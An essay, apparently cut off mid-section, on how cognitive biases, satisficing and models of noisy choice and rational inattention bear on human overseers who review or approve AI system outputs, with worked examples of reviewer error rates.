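# Cognitive biases and bounded rationality in human overseers

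## What a human overseer does and what rational choice would require

A human overseer monitors, evaluates, approves or overrides what an automated system does. Examples include a radiologist who rereads a scan after software has flagged a bleed, an official who signs off a benefits decision, and an engineer who reviews code from an AI system. How well overseers do the job depends partly on cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement that lean in a predictable direction. It also depends on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s for decision making with limited information, time and computing ability.

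Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers build many AI systems hoping to improve on the decisions of human experts, yet those same experts then end up supervising the systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. Whether an overseer can prevent them depends on what that person can notice and work out in the time available, which varies with the job.

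### Four tasks

Monitoring a process means following a system's behaviour over time and looking for signs of trouble. Gaube and colleagues describe it as gradually building up evidence until the overseer has enough to justify stepping in. This works only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer notices it and reads it correctly. In their hospital example, a clinical safety officer watches for drift in a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. Such drift may show up only in the totals, with no single scan looking odd. Overseers soon reach human limits in this work, because people can keep track of only about four or five objects at once, according to experiments summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*.

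Monitoring does not have to happen live. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review, in which a person goes through a system's past actions at intervals, will become more common as AI agents take on more work, because it lets one person oversee more. But by then the actions have already taken effect, so the reviewer can change only what the system does next.

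Judging an output is a narrower task, in which the reviewer decides whether one item, such as a diagnosis or a piece of code, is right. This is the easiest of the overseer's tasks to score because a right answer often exists, even if nobody learns it until months later.

Approving an action adds a decision with consequences, and here it matters a good deal what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare an approval requirement to a gate, since the process stops until someone opens it, and a veto to a switch, since the process runs until someone stops it. A well-known scale of automation puts approval and veto on neighbouring levels, as if a veto were just slightly more automation. Baum and Laux regard the step as a change in kind, and for anyone interested in lapses of attention it surely is one. A distracted approver holds up the work,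 while a distracted veto-holder lets everything through. (An approver who clicks "yes" out of habit also lets everything through, and then the gate protects nobody.)

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for people in the switch position who have the preparation and the means to intervene. On their usage, a clerk who has to sign every decision is part of the process and does not oversee it by signing. That distinction is sensible in law, but the broader sense works better for studying judgement, because the clerk and the veto-holder must both decide, on imperfect evidence, whether the machine has made a mistake.

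Supplying judgements for training differs from an overseer's other tasks because the person does not block or release anything. The person labels examples or says which of two outputs is better, and developers use the answers to adjust the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such judgements to build a reward model, a function that scores the system's outputs, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well. Any mistake in the judgements takes effect later, through the behaviour of the trained system.

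### The benchmark

Calling an overseer's judgement poor assumes a standard of good judgement. The usual standard combines a theory of choice with a rule for learning from evidence.

The theory of choice is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights. For each available action, multiply the utility of every possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total:

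EU(action) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p their probabilities under that action and u their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the formula follows from three conditions on a person's preferences among gambles. The person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never form a cycle; no gamble is infinitely better than another; and mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the person prefers.

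Bayes' rule covers the learning. In its odds form, for an output that may be wrong and a piece of evidence e, it reads:

P(wrong | e) / P(good | e) = [P(wrong) / P(good)] × [P(e | wrong) / P(e | good)]

The first ratio on the right comes from the base rate, which is how common errors are among all cases. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often the evidence appears with wrong outputs than with good ones. The rule gives surprising results when the condition is rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a drug test that detects 95% of heroin users and clears 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use the drug. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 23% chance of being a user, which is more than seven times the base rate but still means that the positive result is probably wrong.

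### A reviewer and a thousand outputs

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs from an AI system, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Wrong outputs (20) | Good outputs (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects (65) | 16 hits | 49 false alarms |
| Reviewer accepts (935) | 4 misses | 931 correct acceptances |

The labels come from signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to the limits of the senses. (Its textbooks call the last cell "correct rejections", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. With a reviewer who accepts and rejects outputs, that name would only confuse.)

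Of the 65 rejections, 16 are correct, or about 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The starting odds of error are 1 to 49, and a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%), so the resulting odds are 16 to 49. People tend to expect a much higher figure, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. The low figure doesn't mean the reviewer is unskilled. If the system got 200 of 1,000 outputs wrong, a reviewer with the same two rates would make 160 correct rejections and 40 mistaken ones, so 80% of the rejections would be correct.

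Whether a reviewer should reject an output that is probably fine depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a miss (accepting a wrong output) carries a loss of 19, a false alarm (rejecting a correct one) carries a loss of 1, and correct decisions carry none. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, the expected loss is 19p for accepting it and 1 − p for rejecting it. Rejecting has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 1/20, so the reviewer should reject any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

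Doctors use the same arithmetic in reverse. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, point out that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but at no lower risk, implicitly treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the ratio of harms is the odds at the threshold. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* includes 19 to 1 at one end of its range of thresholds for sending a sample to an expert, so that ratio is not outlandish.

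With these costs, the review is well worth having. Accepting all 1,000 outputs unread would cost 20 × 19 = 380, while the reviewer's mistakes cost 4 × 19 + 49 = 125. But if misses and false alarms were equally costly, accepting everything would cost 20 and the review 53. A competent reviewer can therefore do net harm when the machine is usually right and the two errors are equally costly. The review breaks even when a miss costs about three times as much as a false alarm.

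The 5% threshold applies to the borderline output, so the average rejected output having a 25% chance of being wrong does not mean that the reviewer is rejecting too little. In signal detection theory, evidence of error comes in degrees, and the observer sets a criterion, a level of suspicion above which to reject. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, show how the best criterion depends on the base rate, the payoffs and how far the evidence from wrong outputs overlaps with the evidence from good ones. If both sets of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook assumption, a reviewer with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate is drawing the line at outputs with roughly a 5% chance of being wrong, which is almost exactly the right threshold. This reviewer makes 53 mistakes per thousand outputs but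 could hardly do better without getting better at telling wrong outputs from good ones.

So a count of mistakes is poor evidence of irrationality, and a hit rate alone is worse, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect one. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain that when people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them, they may have become worse at telling signal from noise, or they may now demand stronger evidence. Suppose the reviewer's hit rate drops from 80% to 60%. A manager who records only the catches cannot tell which change has happened. If the reviewer has adopted a stricter criterion, then on the same bell-curve assumption false alarms should also fall, from 49 to about a dozen. If the reviewer has become worse at discriminating, false alarms may stay the same or rise.

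### Bias, noise and the cost of thinking

None of this arithmetic describes how people reason. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, distinguishes three kinds of theory that are easily confused. Normative theories set the standard for evaluating a judgement, as expected utility and Bayes' rule do here. Descriptive theories explain what people do. Prescriptive theories are designs for improving judgement, such as a checklist, a training course or a better default setting. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who derives the standard from observed behaviour, assuming that people are rational, will conclude that people are rational and need no help.

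The standard for judging an overseer's choices varies with the task. Whether a scan shows a bleed is a matter of fact, so a critic can check whether the radiologist is right. But which of two essays is better may depend on somebody's values, and then the critic can often ask only that a person's judgements be consistent with one another. This is a problem for training on human judgements, because many of the questions are of this second kind.

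Baron calls a departure from the normative standard a bias when it is systematic, and gives the example of people who stick with a default option when another is equally good or better. (Signal detection theorists also say "bias" for where an observer sets the criterion, which need not be an error at all.) Noise is unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree, as when two reviewers give the same output different verdicts. When people estimate a quantity, the two combine neatly:

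average squared error = bias² + variance

where bias is the gap between the average estimate and the truth, and the variance measures the noise. Say an output has a 10% chance of being wrong. Four reviewers put the chance at 2%, 6%, 14% and 18%; another four say 3%, 4%, 4% and 5%. The average squared error is nearly the same in both groups, 40 against 36.5. Averaging the scattered estimates gives exactly 10%, and the output is rightly rejected at the 5% threshold. Averaging the close-set ones gives 4%, and the output goes through. The second group would also look the more reliable to anyone who checked only whether its members agreed.

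Some departures from the ideal occur because thinking takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. Strict theory requires that person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. The same problem arises in review. In the running example, mistakes cause a loss of 125 per 1,000 outputs, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1. Even a flawless further check would therefore be worth at most an eighth of a false alarm per output. If the time it took were worth more than that, it would be rational to leave the errors in.

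People use heuristics, simple rules that rely on part of the available information, to judge or choose. A reviewer might accept any answer whose figures add up and whose sources exist. Whether that rule is a sensible shortcut or a bias depends on which errors it misses, and philosophers disagree about what standard to judge it by. Some hold that ideal standards still apply and that people should approximate them as best they can. Others, in the tradition of Simon, would replace them with a standard that limited agents can meet. The dispute matters less for overseers, provided that either standard counts the effort of checking as well as the harm from mistakes.

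### Why the overseer needs a model

How best to spend money on a review process depends on why reviewers err. A second opinion helps against noise but does little about a bias that both reviewers share. Better evidence or training can improve discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from good ones. If reviewers already discriminate well but set their criterion for rejecting an output too high or too low, it may be enough to tell them the base rate of wrong outputs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

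Developers who train AI systems on human judgements see the verdicts and have to infer the quality of the outputs from them. If they treated all 65 of the reviewer's rejected outputs as bad, they would be wrong about three-quarters of them. A developer who knew the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates could correct for this by treating each rejection as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, rather than as proof that the output is bad. This correction works only if the false alarms are scattered at random among the good outputs. If they fall mostly on answers that admit uncertainty, for example, training on more judgements from the same reviewer will teach the system more thoroughly to sound sure of itself.

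## Satisficing in individuals and firms

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, doubted that anyone works out expected utilities when a decision is at all complicated. His doubts went back to a study of Milwaukee's public playgrounds in 1934–35. The heads of the school board and the public works department, which ran the playgrounds jointly, agreed on the aims but kept quarrelling over how to divide the money between upkeep and play supervision. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled wondering why they did not compare the benefit of an extra dollar spent on each, as his economics books suggested. He concluded that they couldn't, because neither had any way to measure what a dollar achieved. Each instead pursued a more immediate goal. One wanted green space in a grey city, and the other wanted children to play together with adult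 guidance.

Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) gave a general account of these limits. People know only some of the consequences of their actions, misjudge how much they will value those consequences, and think of very few of their options. The book explained less well how people manage to choose, which Simon took up in a 1955 paper.

### Stopping at good enough

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, starts from the options that a person considers, which may be far fewer than the options that exist. Each can lead to one or more outcomes. The person does not rank the outcomes but sorts them into two classes:

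V(s) = 1 if outcome s is satisfactory, and 0 if it is not

The aspiration level is the lowest value at which an outcome counts as satisfactory. In Simon's example, someone selling a house will accept $15,000, so every offer of at least that amount scores 1 and every lower offer scores 0.

One objection to the two-valued scale is that any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that sellers often get offers one at a time and have to answer each before seeing the next, so they may never have to choose between those two prices. The scale can also be a fair approximation when money beyond the threshold adds little to the seller's satisfaction.

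At first the person has only a rough idea of which options lead to which outcomes, and finding out takes effort. The two-valued scale saves much of that effort. The person picks some satisfactory outcomes, investigates only the options that might lead to them, and stops at the first option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. More information could not improve the choice, because satisfactory outcomes already have the highest score, 1. Simon later called this procedure satisficing.

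Satisficing also works for people who have several goals and no way of trading one off against another. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and the pleasantness of the work, and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he examined fewer than 100 in each case by looking for a move that might lead to a clearly won position and then checking the opponent's replies. Two positions are weak evidence about how chess players think, but they show how much work the procedure can save. It saves that much only when a player can recognise a good share of the winning positions as won.

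How well a simple rule works also depends on the environment. In a companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food and then heads for it. Suppose each step brings 1,000 new places into view and one place in 10,000 has food. The chance of seeing no food in 100 steps is then about 1 in 22,000, so an animal that can last that long between meals hardly needs a cleverer strategy. If only one place in a million has food, that chance rises to about nine in ten.

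### Where an optimiser would stop

Now take a seller who does optimise. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each costs c to obtain. If the seller's threshold is t, one more offer beats it by (1 − t)²/2 on average, counting offers below t as no gain. Searching on is worthwhile as long as this figure exceeds c, so the best threshold is the one at which the two are equal:

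t = 1 − √(2c)

An offer clears the threshold with probability 1 − t, so the search takes 1/(1 − t) offers on average.

| Cost per offer | Best threshold | Average number of offers | Average price accepted | Average price minus search costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The last column matches the threshold because a seller who is offered exactly the threshold should be indifferent between accepting and carrying on. Simon derived the same condition for a seller whose prospects change from day to day. The best acceptance price today is the amount the seller would get on average by not selling today.

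The threshold need not be exact. If each offer costs 0.02, a seller who sets it at 0.6 or 0.9 still nets 0.75 on average, compared with 0.8 at the best threshold. But setting it much too high can be ruinous. A threshold of 0.99 takes 100 offers on average and leaves the seller with a net loss of about 1, the highest price the house could fetch.

The seller has to know c and the odds of every future offer to calculate the best threshold, but not to use one. Simon's more "bumbling" seller starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until some buyer meets it. In general, aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A person who finds nothing satisfactory can also look for more options before lowering the standard, and Simon thought that more persistent people do this more. When he gave friends and students a problem in which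 one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer alternatives that the problem did not allow.

### Is it just optimisation with search costs?

In 1961 the economist George Stigler published a theory of search in which someone shopping for a used car keeps looking until another quote is no longer worth its cost. On this theory, satisficing looks like ordinary optimisation that includes the cost of searching. This view has some mathematical support. Radner notes in *Satisficing* that when each observation costs the same and the searcher knows the odds, the optimal rule is to stop at the first option that meets an aspiration level.

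Simon had worked out the house sale in the same way himself, and he allowed that aspirations which adjust for long enough might end up at the optimum. What he rejected was Stigler's picture of the person doing the searching. Someone who finds it too hard to evaluate all the options will hardly find it easier to estimate the costs and benefits of evaluating them as well. Radner adds that people could also try to optimise their way of searching, and then their way of improving that, so at some level the assumption of optimising has to give out. (Economists who work on rational inattention, in which people choose how much to learn given that learning is costly, have kept that assumption.)

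An aspiration level is also not always the best rule. Suppose a seller does not know whether the neighbourhood is cheap, so that every buyer will offer $100,000, or fashionable, so that half will offer $120,000 and half $200,000. The seller should accept a first offer of $100,000, because every other offer will be the same. But if waiting costs little, the seller should refuse a first offer of $120,000, because it shows that the neighbourhood is fashionable. A seller who used a single threshold could not accept the lower offer and refuse the higher one.

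Simon's account of how people search is the stronger one, but almost any choice will fit it unless a theorist can specify the aspiration level beforehand. If the house sells for $14,000, the theorist can say that the seller must have lowered the acceptable price. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) gives this vagueness as one possible reason why economists were slow to adopt his approach, and notes that there is still no accepted theory of how aspirations change. The theory is easier to test on firms than on individuals because researchers can estimate a firm's target from its past results and those of its rivals.

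### Firms that search when something goes wrong

Richard Cyert and James March, who worked with Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, applied these ideas to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Their firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. It does not maximise profit. It has separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit, and each goal is an aspiration level. Cyert and March proposed that a target moves with experience:

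new target = a₁ × old target + a₂ × own last result + a₃ × comparable firms' last result

where the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a firm that aimed for 10% growth, managed 6% and saw its rivals manage 8% would next aim for 8.4%.

While a firm meets its targets, it follows standard procedures for tasks such as setting prices and ordering stock. When it misses a target, people look for a remedy, starting near the symptom and near what the firm already does, and they stop once the figure is back on target. If sales fall, the sales department reviews its own prices and advertising well before anyone questions the quality of the product.

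The departments' goals may conflict, and the firm never fully resolves these conflicts. It lets each department pursue its own goal and attends to one complaint at a time, perhaps steadying production one month and rushing out orders for the sales staff the next. Spare resources, which Cyert and March called organisational slack, help the firm tolerate the inconsistency. Specialists also see different problems in the same facts. In 1958, Simon and DeWitt Dearborn analysed how executives read a business-school case about a troubled company. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

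The early evidence came from observing companies. Cyert, Simon and Trow (1956) followed one business decision and found that the decision-makers looked for a satisfactory alternative rather than the best one. They also observed that organisations often have to find the problem before they can look for a solution. By 1978 there were many such case studies. Simon thought nearly all of them fitted the theory, but admitted that nobody knew how to use them to test it formally.

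Later researchers compared firms above and below their aspirations, with less consistent results. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship*, a meta-analysis of 259 results from 154 studies, found that firms' responses vary widely. The evidence that performance affects search is stronger than the evidence that it affects actual change. Another meta-analysis, *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, attributes much of the conflict between studies to differences in the kind of feedback, the action researchers measured and the firm's circumstances. *Self-Assessment versus Self-Improvement Motives*, which draws on 99 studies, proposes that a firm's response also depends on why it compares itself with a particular group of rivals.

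It is harder to say whether falling short makes firms take more risks. *Disentangling Risk and Change*, by Kacperczyk and colleagues (2015), points out that many studies treat organisational changes, such as acquisitions, as always risky. But a struggling firm may change course to make itself safer, so a study that counts changes cannot show that firms sought more risk. Failure also does not reliably prompt a search for alternatives. People who have invested heavily in a failing project sometimes invest even more, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

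### A reviewer who stops when the output looks acceptable

A reviewer with a single AI output can follow much the same stopping rule as someone choosing from a stream of offers, by checking until the output looks acceptable and then approving it. This may be sensible. In the earlier batch of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and a miss again counts as 19 false alarms. Suppose the reviewer can make up to three checks, each of which catches half of the remaining errors and raises no false alarms. If each check counts as 0.06 false alarms per output, running it on the whole batch counts as about 60.

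| Check | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 190 | 60 |
| Second | 5 | 95 | 60 |
| Third | 2.5 | 47.5 | 60 |

The reviewer should stop after two checks and let five errors through. If 200 of the outputs were wrong, the third check would prevent a loss of 475 and be well worth making.

A satisficing reviewer doesn't do this sum and often doesn't know how many outputs are wrong, so they have to rely on experience. House sellers see every offer they refuse, but reviewers may never hear about an error they let through, even though they can see the backlog growing by the hour. If people search for solutions when they notice a shortfall, as Cyert and March proposed, a long queue will lead reviewers to look for quicker ways to check, while a fall in accuracy may not prompt any search.

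A strong chess player can safely stop searching at a position that looks clearly won, because such positions nearly always are won. A reviewer who stops at a polished answer with real sources takes a risk by assuming that polished answers are just as reliable. Simon observed that people can satisfice either by solving a simplified problem exactly or by finding a tolerable solution to a more realistic one. A reviewer who verifies every citation but never asks whether the argument follows has solved the simplified problem. Spending more time on citations won't help, but a different standard might, such as approving an answer only when the reviewer can explain why its conclusion holds.

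When an AI system supplies several drafts, their order also affects which one a satisficer chooses, because a satisficer takes the first that passes, while an optimiser would read them all and pick the best. A developer who controls the order therefore partly controls the satisficer's choice.

People who oversee several systems also have to decide which one to look at. Radner analyses a manager who always attends to whichever activity is doing worst, which he calls "putting out fires". Each activity tends to improve while it has the manager's attention and to deteriorate otherwise, with some randomness in both. Suppose an activity gains 3 points a week on average with attention and loses 1 without it. With three activities, each can grow by an average of a third of a point a week. With four, the average growth is zero, and eventually one of them will fail. Radner proved that no other way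 of dividing attention would then give all four any chance of lasting indefinitely.

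## Economic models of noisy choice, limited attention and limited strategic reasoning

Unlike Radner's manager, who follows the same rule every time, a real reviewer who sees the same output twice, a week apart, may accept it once and reject it once. The simplest economic models of this inconsistency assume that people know roughly what each option is worth and choose with some randomness. In richer models, people decide how much attention to pay, or think only a step or two ahead about what somebody else will do.

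### Choosing with noise

Under the logit choice rule, better options are more likely to be chosen but never certain to be:

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / [exp(λ·u(a)) + exp(λ·u(b)) + …]

Here u is the value of an option, the sum runs over all the options, and λ, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. Suppose an output has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the loss is again 19 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Accepting the output has an expected loss of 1.9 and rejecting it 0.9, so rejecting is better by 1. A reviewer with λ = 1 rejects 73% of such outputs, and one with λ = 0.2 rejects 55%. At λ = 0 the reviewer is equally likely to accept or reject. When λ is above 0, the reviewer chooses the worse option less often as the difference in expected loss grows. If the chance of error is 15%, rejecting is better by 2, and the reviewer with λ = 1 rejects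 88% of the time.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 from the assumption that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the other two. The rule also follows if people pick whatever looks best but misjudge each option's value by a random amount, provided the misjudgements have one particular distribution. Matějka and McKay point out in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the misjudgements should have that distribution.

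Luce's assumption leads to odd predictions when some options are near-duplicates. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960 with the example of a traveller who is equally likely to take a train or a red bus. If the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the rule gives each of the three a one-third chance, so the chance of taking the train falls from one-half to one-third. The rule would likewise predict more rejections from a review form with two buttons that both reject the output than from a form with one.

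The rule also cannot describe someone who reliably picks the worse of two options, because for any λ above zero it predicts that they will pick the better one more than half the time. Someone who keeps putting off a tedious check and keeps regretting it (economists call this present bias) errs in a predictable direction, which random noise cannot reproduce.

Fitting λ to data is easy, but using the fitted value elsewhere is risky. The value depends on the units, so λ = 1 with losses in dollars becomes 0.01 with losses in cents. More seriously, it reflects everything that makes choices erratic, including fatigue, a badly designed screen and indifference. There's little reason to expect a value estimated from reviews of short answers on a quiet morning to hold for long reports at the end of a shift.

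### Noisy players who expect noise

Sometimes the value of an option depends on what another person does. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended noisy choice to such cases with quantal response equilibrium. Each player follows a noisy choice rule such as logit and has correct beliefs about how often the others will choose each option, including by mistake.

Consider an inspector and a supplier. A check costs the inspector 1, and bad work that goes unchecked costs the inspector 4. Cutting corners saves the supplier 1, but a supplier who is caught pays a fine. If the supplier cuts corners with probability q and the inspector checks with probability p, checking is better than not checking by 4q − 1, and cutting corners is better than honest work by 1 − (fine × p). With logit choices, the equilibrium is the pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations at once:

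p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − fine × p)))

The usual benchmark is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's behaviour is a best response to the other's, with no mistakes.

| | Supplier cuts corners, fine of 2 | Inspector checks, fine of 2 | Supplier cuts corners, fine of 4 | Inspector checks, fine of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Logit equilibrium, λ = 1 | 42% | 66% | 26% | 51% |

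In the Nash equilibrium, doubling the fine does not make the supplier cheat less. Whatever the fine, the inspector is willing to randomize between checking and not checking only if q is exactly 25%, so the only change is that the inspector checks half as often. In the logit equilibrium, a bigger fine does reduce cheating, as most people would expect.

Experiments favour the ordinary intuition that people choose an option more often when its payoff rises. In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported results from a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. When they raised the first player's prize for one of the two matches from 80 cents to $3.20, the share of first players choosing that side rose from 48% to 96%, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts that it would stay at 50%.

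This is good evidence about the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for the model as a whole. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in a single game if the theorist may choose any distribution for the noise. A real test has to fix the form of the noise and use the same λ across games. McKelvey and Palfrey's own estimates of λ tended to rise as players gained experience, so an estimate from people's first few rounds will probably understate how well they play later. The assumption of correct beliefs is also most doubtful when people are new to a game.

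### Paying for information

The logit rule takes the noise as given, but a reviewer can reduce it by reading more carefully. Whether that is worth the trouble depends on the stakes. Christopher Sims, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, built this decision into the theory of rational inattention, in which people solve the following problem before they choose:

maximise: expected payoff − κ × information acquired

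Here κ is the price of one unit of information. Sims borrowed the measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which uncertainty is called entropy. If p is the chance that an output is wrong, the entropy is −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p). Entropy is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.098 when p is 2%, and zero when the reviewer is sure. The information acquired is the average amount by which entropy falls. Matějka and McKay motivate this measure with a person who pays for each yes-or-no question they ask, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the fall in entropy.

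Solving the model takes two steps. A reviewer gains nothing by distinguishing between findings that lead to the same verdict, so a sensible reviewer acquires only the information that shows up in the verdicts:

information = the average of ln[P(verdict | truth) / P(verdict)]

Someone who approves everything gives the same verdict whatever the truth, so the ratio is always 1 and the information is zero. Now hold the truth fixed and imagine shifting a little probability from "accept" to "reject". If the plan is already the best one, this cannot help, which means that

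u(verdict, truth) − κ·ln[P(verdict | truth) / P(verdict)]

has to be the same for every verdict that the reviewer ever gives. Rearranging, and writing u(R) and u(A) for the payoffs of rejecting and accepting given the truth, produces the choice rule:

P(reject | truth) = P(reject)·exp(u(R)/κ) / [P(reject)·exp(u(R)/κ) + P(accept)·exp(u(A)/κ)]

This is Matějka and McKay's main result. It is the logit rule with λ = 1/κ, except that the reviewer's overall rates of rejecting and accepting shift each decision toward the more frequent choice. These rates work like habits, although the model derives them from the base rate, the payoffs and κ rather than from the reviewer's past decisions. If the options look equally promising beforehand, the rates are equal and the result reduces to the plain logit rule.

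The tilt matters a great deal when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are wrong and κ = 5 (so λ = 0.2), a reviewer following the plain rule would reject 98% of wrong outputs and 45% of good ones, which no workplace would tolerate. Under the tilted rule, the reviewer would reject 81% of wrong outputs and 7% of good ones, close to the 80% and 5% in the running example.

The model also works for Debreu's bus example. Someone who knows that the two buses are equally fast treats them as one option, so adding a bus of another colour doesn't make that person less likely to choose the train. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adapts the two-option formula to the human comparisons that developers use to train AI systems, and notes that the formula does not apply when the person is certain beforehand how much better one option is. Such a person has nothing to learn and picks the better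 option.

### When a reviewer stops looking

Approving everything always satisfies the choice rule, because a reviewer whose overall rejection rate is zero will reject nothing whatever the truth. The rule therefore can't determine whether approving everything is optimal. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, give the condition for such a plan to be optimal. For each ignored option, the average of exp(advantage/κ) over the possible truths must be at most 1, where "advantage" is the ignored option's payoff minus the chosen option's.

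For the reviewer, rejecting a good output is worse than accepting it by 1, and rejecting a wrong one is better by 19. With 2% of outputs wrong, approving everything is therefore optimal when

0.98·exp(−1/κ) + 0.02·exp(19/κ) ≤ 1

At κ = 12 the left side is 0.999 and the condition holds. At κ = 11.5 it is 1.003 and the condition fails. The exact crossing point is about 11.9. If the system improves and only 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, the condition becomes

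0.995·exp(−1/κ) + 0.005·exp(19/κ) ≤ 1

and the reviewer stops looking once κ exceeds about 5.35. Below the crossing points, the choice rule gives the following rates:

| Information cost κ | Errors caught (2% wrong) | Good outputs rejected (2% wrong) | Errors caught (0.5% wrong) | Good outputs rejected (0.5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 81% | 7.3% | 18% | 0.4% |
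| 8 | 45% | 6.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for κ = 5 is the most surprising. When the system makes a quarter as many errors, the share the reviewer catches falls from 81% to 18%, so the number that get past review rises slightly, from 3.8 to 4.1 per 1,000 outputs. The better system only saves the reviewer effort and spares good outputs from rejection. The reviewer is still behaving optimally, in the sense of maximizing expected payoff minus the cost of information.

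That standard uses the reviewer's own stakes, which may be much smaller than the harm. Because only the ratio of payoffs to κ matters, a reviewer who personally feels a tenth of the loss from each kind of error behaves as if κ were ten times as large, and with 2% errors will stop looking once the actual κ exceeds 1.2.

The entropy measure probably underestimates the effort needed to find rare errors. Becoming certain about an output with a 2% chance of error takes about a seventh as much information as becoming certain about a coin toss. That would be a fair measure of effort if the reviewer could find out with one question whether anything in a stack of thirty outputs was wrong. But a reviewer who has to read the outputs one by one spends the same time on each, however rare the errors are. If a perfect check had a fixed cost per output, the highest cost at which checking was worthwhile would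 fall from 0.38 to 0.095 when errors fell from 2% to 0.5%. That is a factor of four, whereas the crossing point for κ falls by a factor of only 2.2. So with a fixed cost per output, improvements in the system would discourage checking even faster.

Limited attention can also leave whole options unexamined. Caplin and colleagues analyse a choice among several goods, only one of which is of high quality. The same mathematics applies to a reviewer choosing between two drafts when only one is sound. If picking the right draft is worth 1 and κ = 1, becoming more than 73% sure is never worth the attention it takes. A reviewer who starts out 75% confident in the first draft should therefore pick it without reading either. One who starts at 60% should examine the drafts, and will end up 73% sure of whichever they choose.

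### Testing attention in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested these predictions on students in New York. The students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and had to work out, for example, whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting, but very few did.

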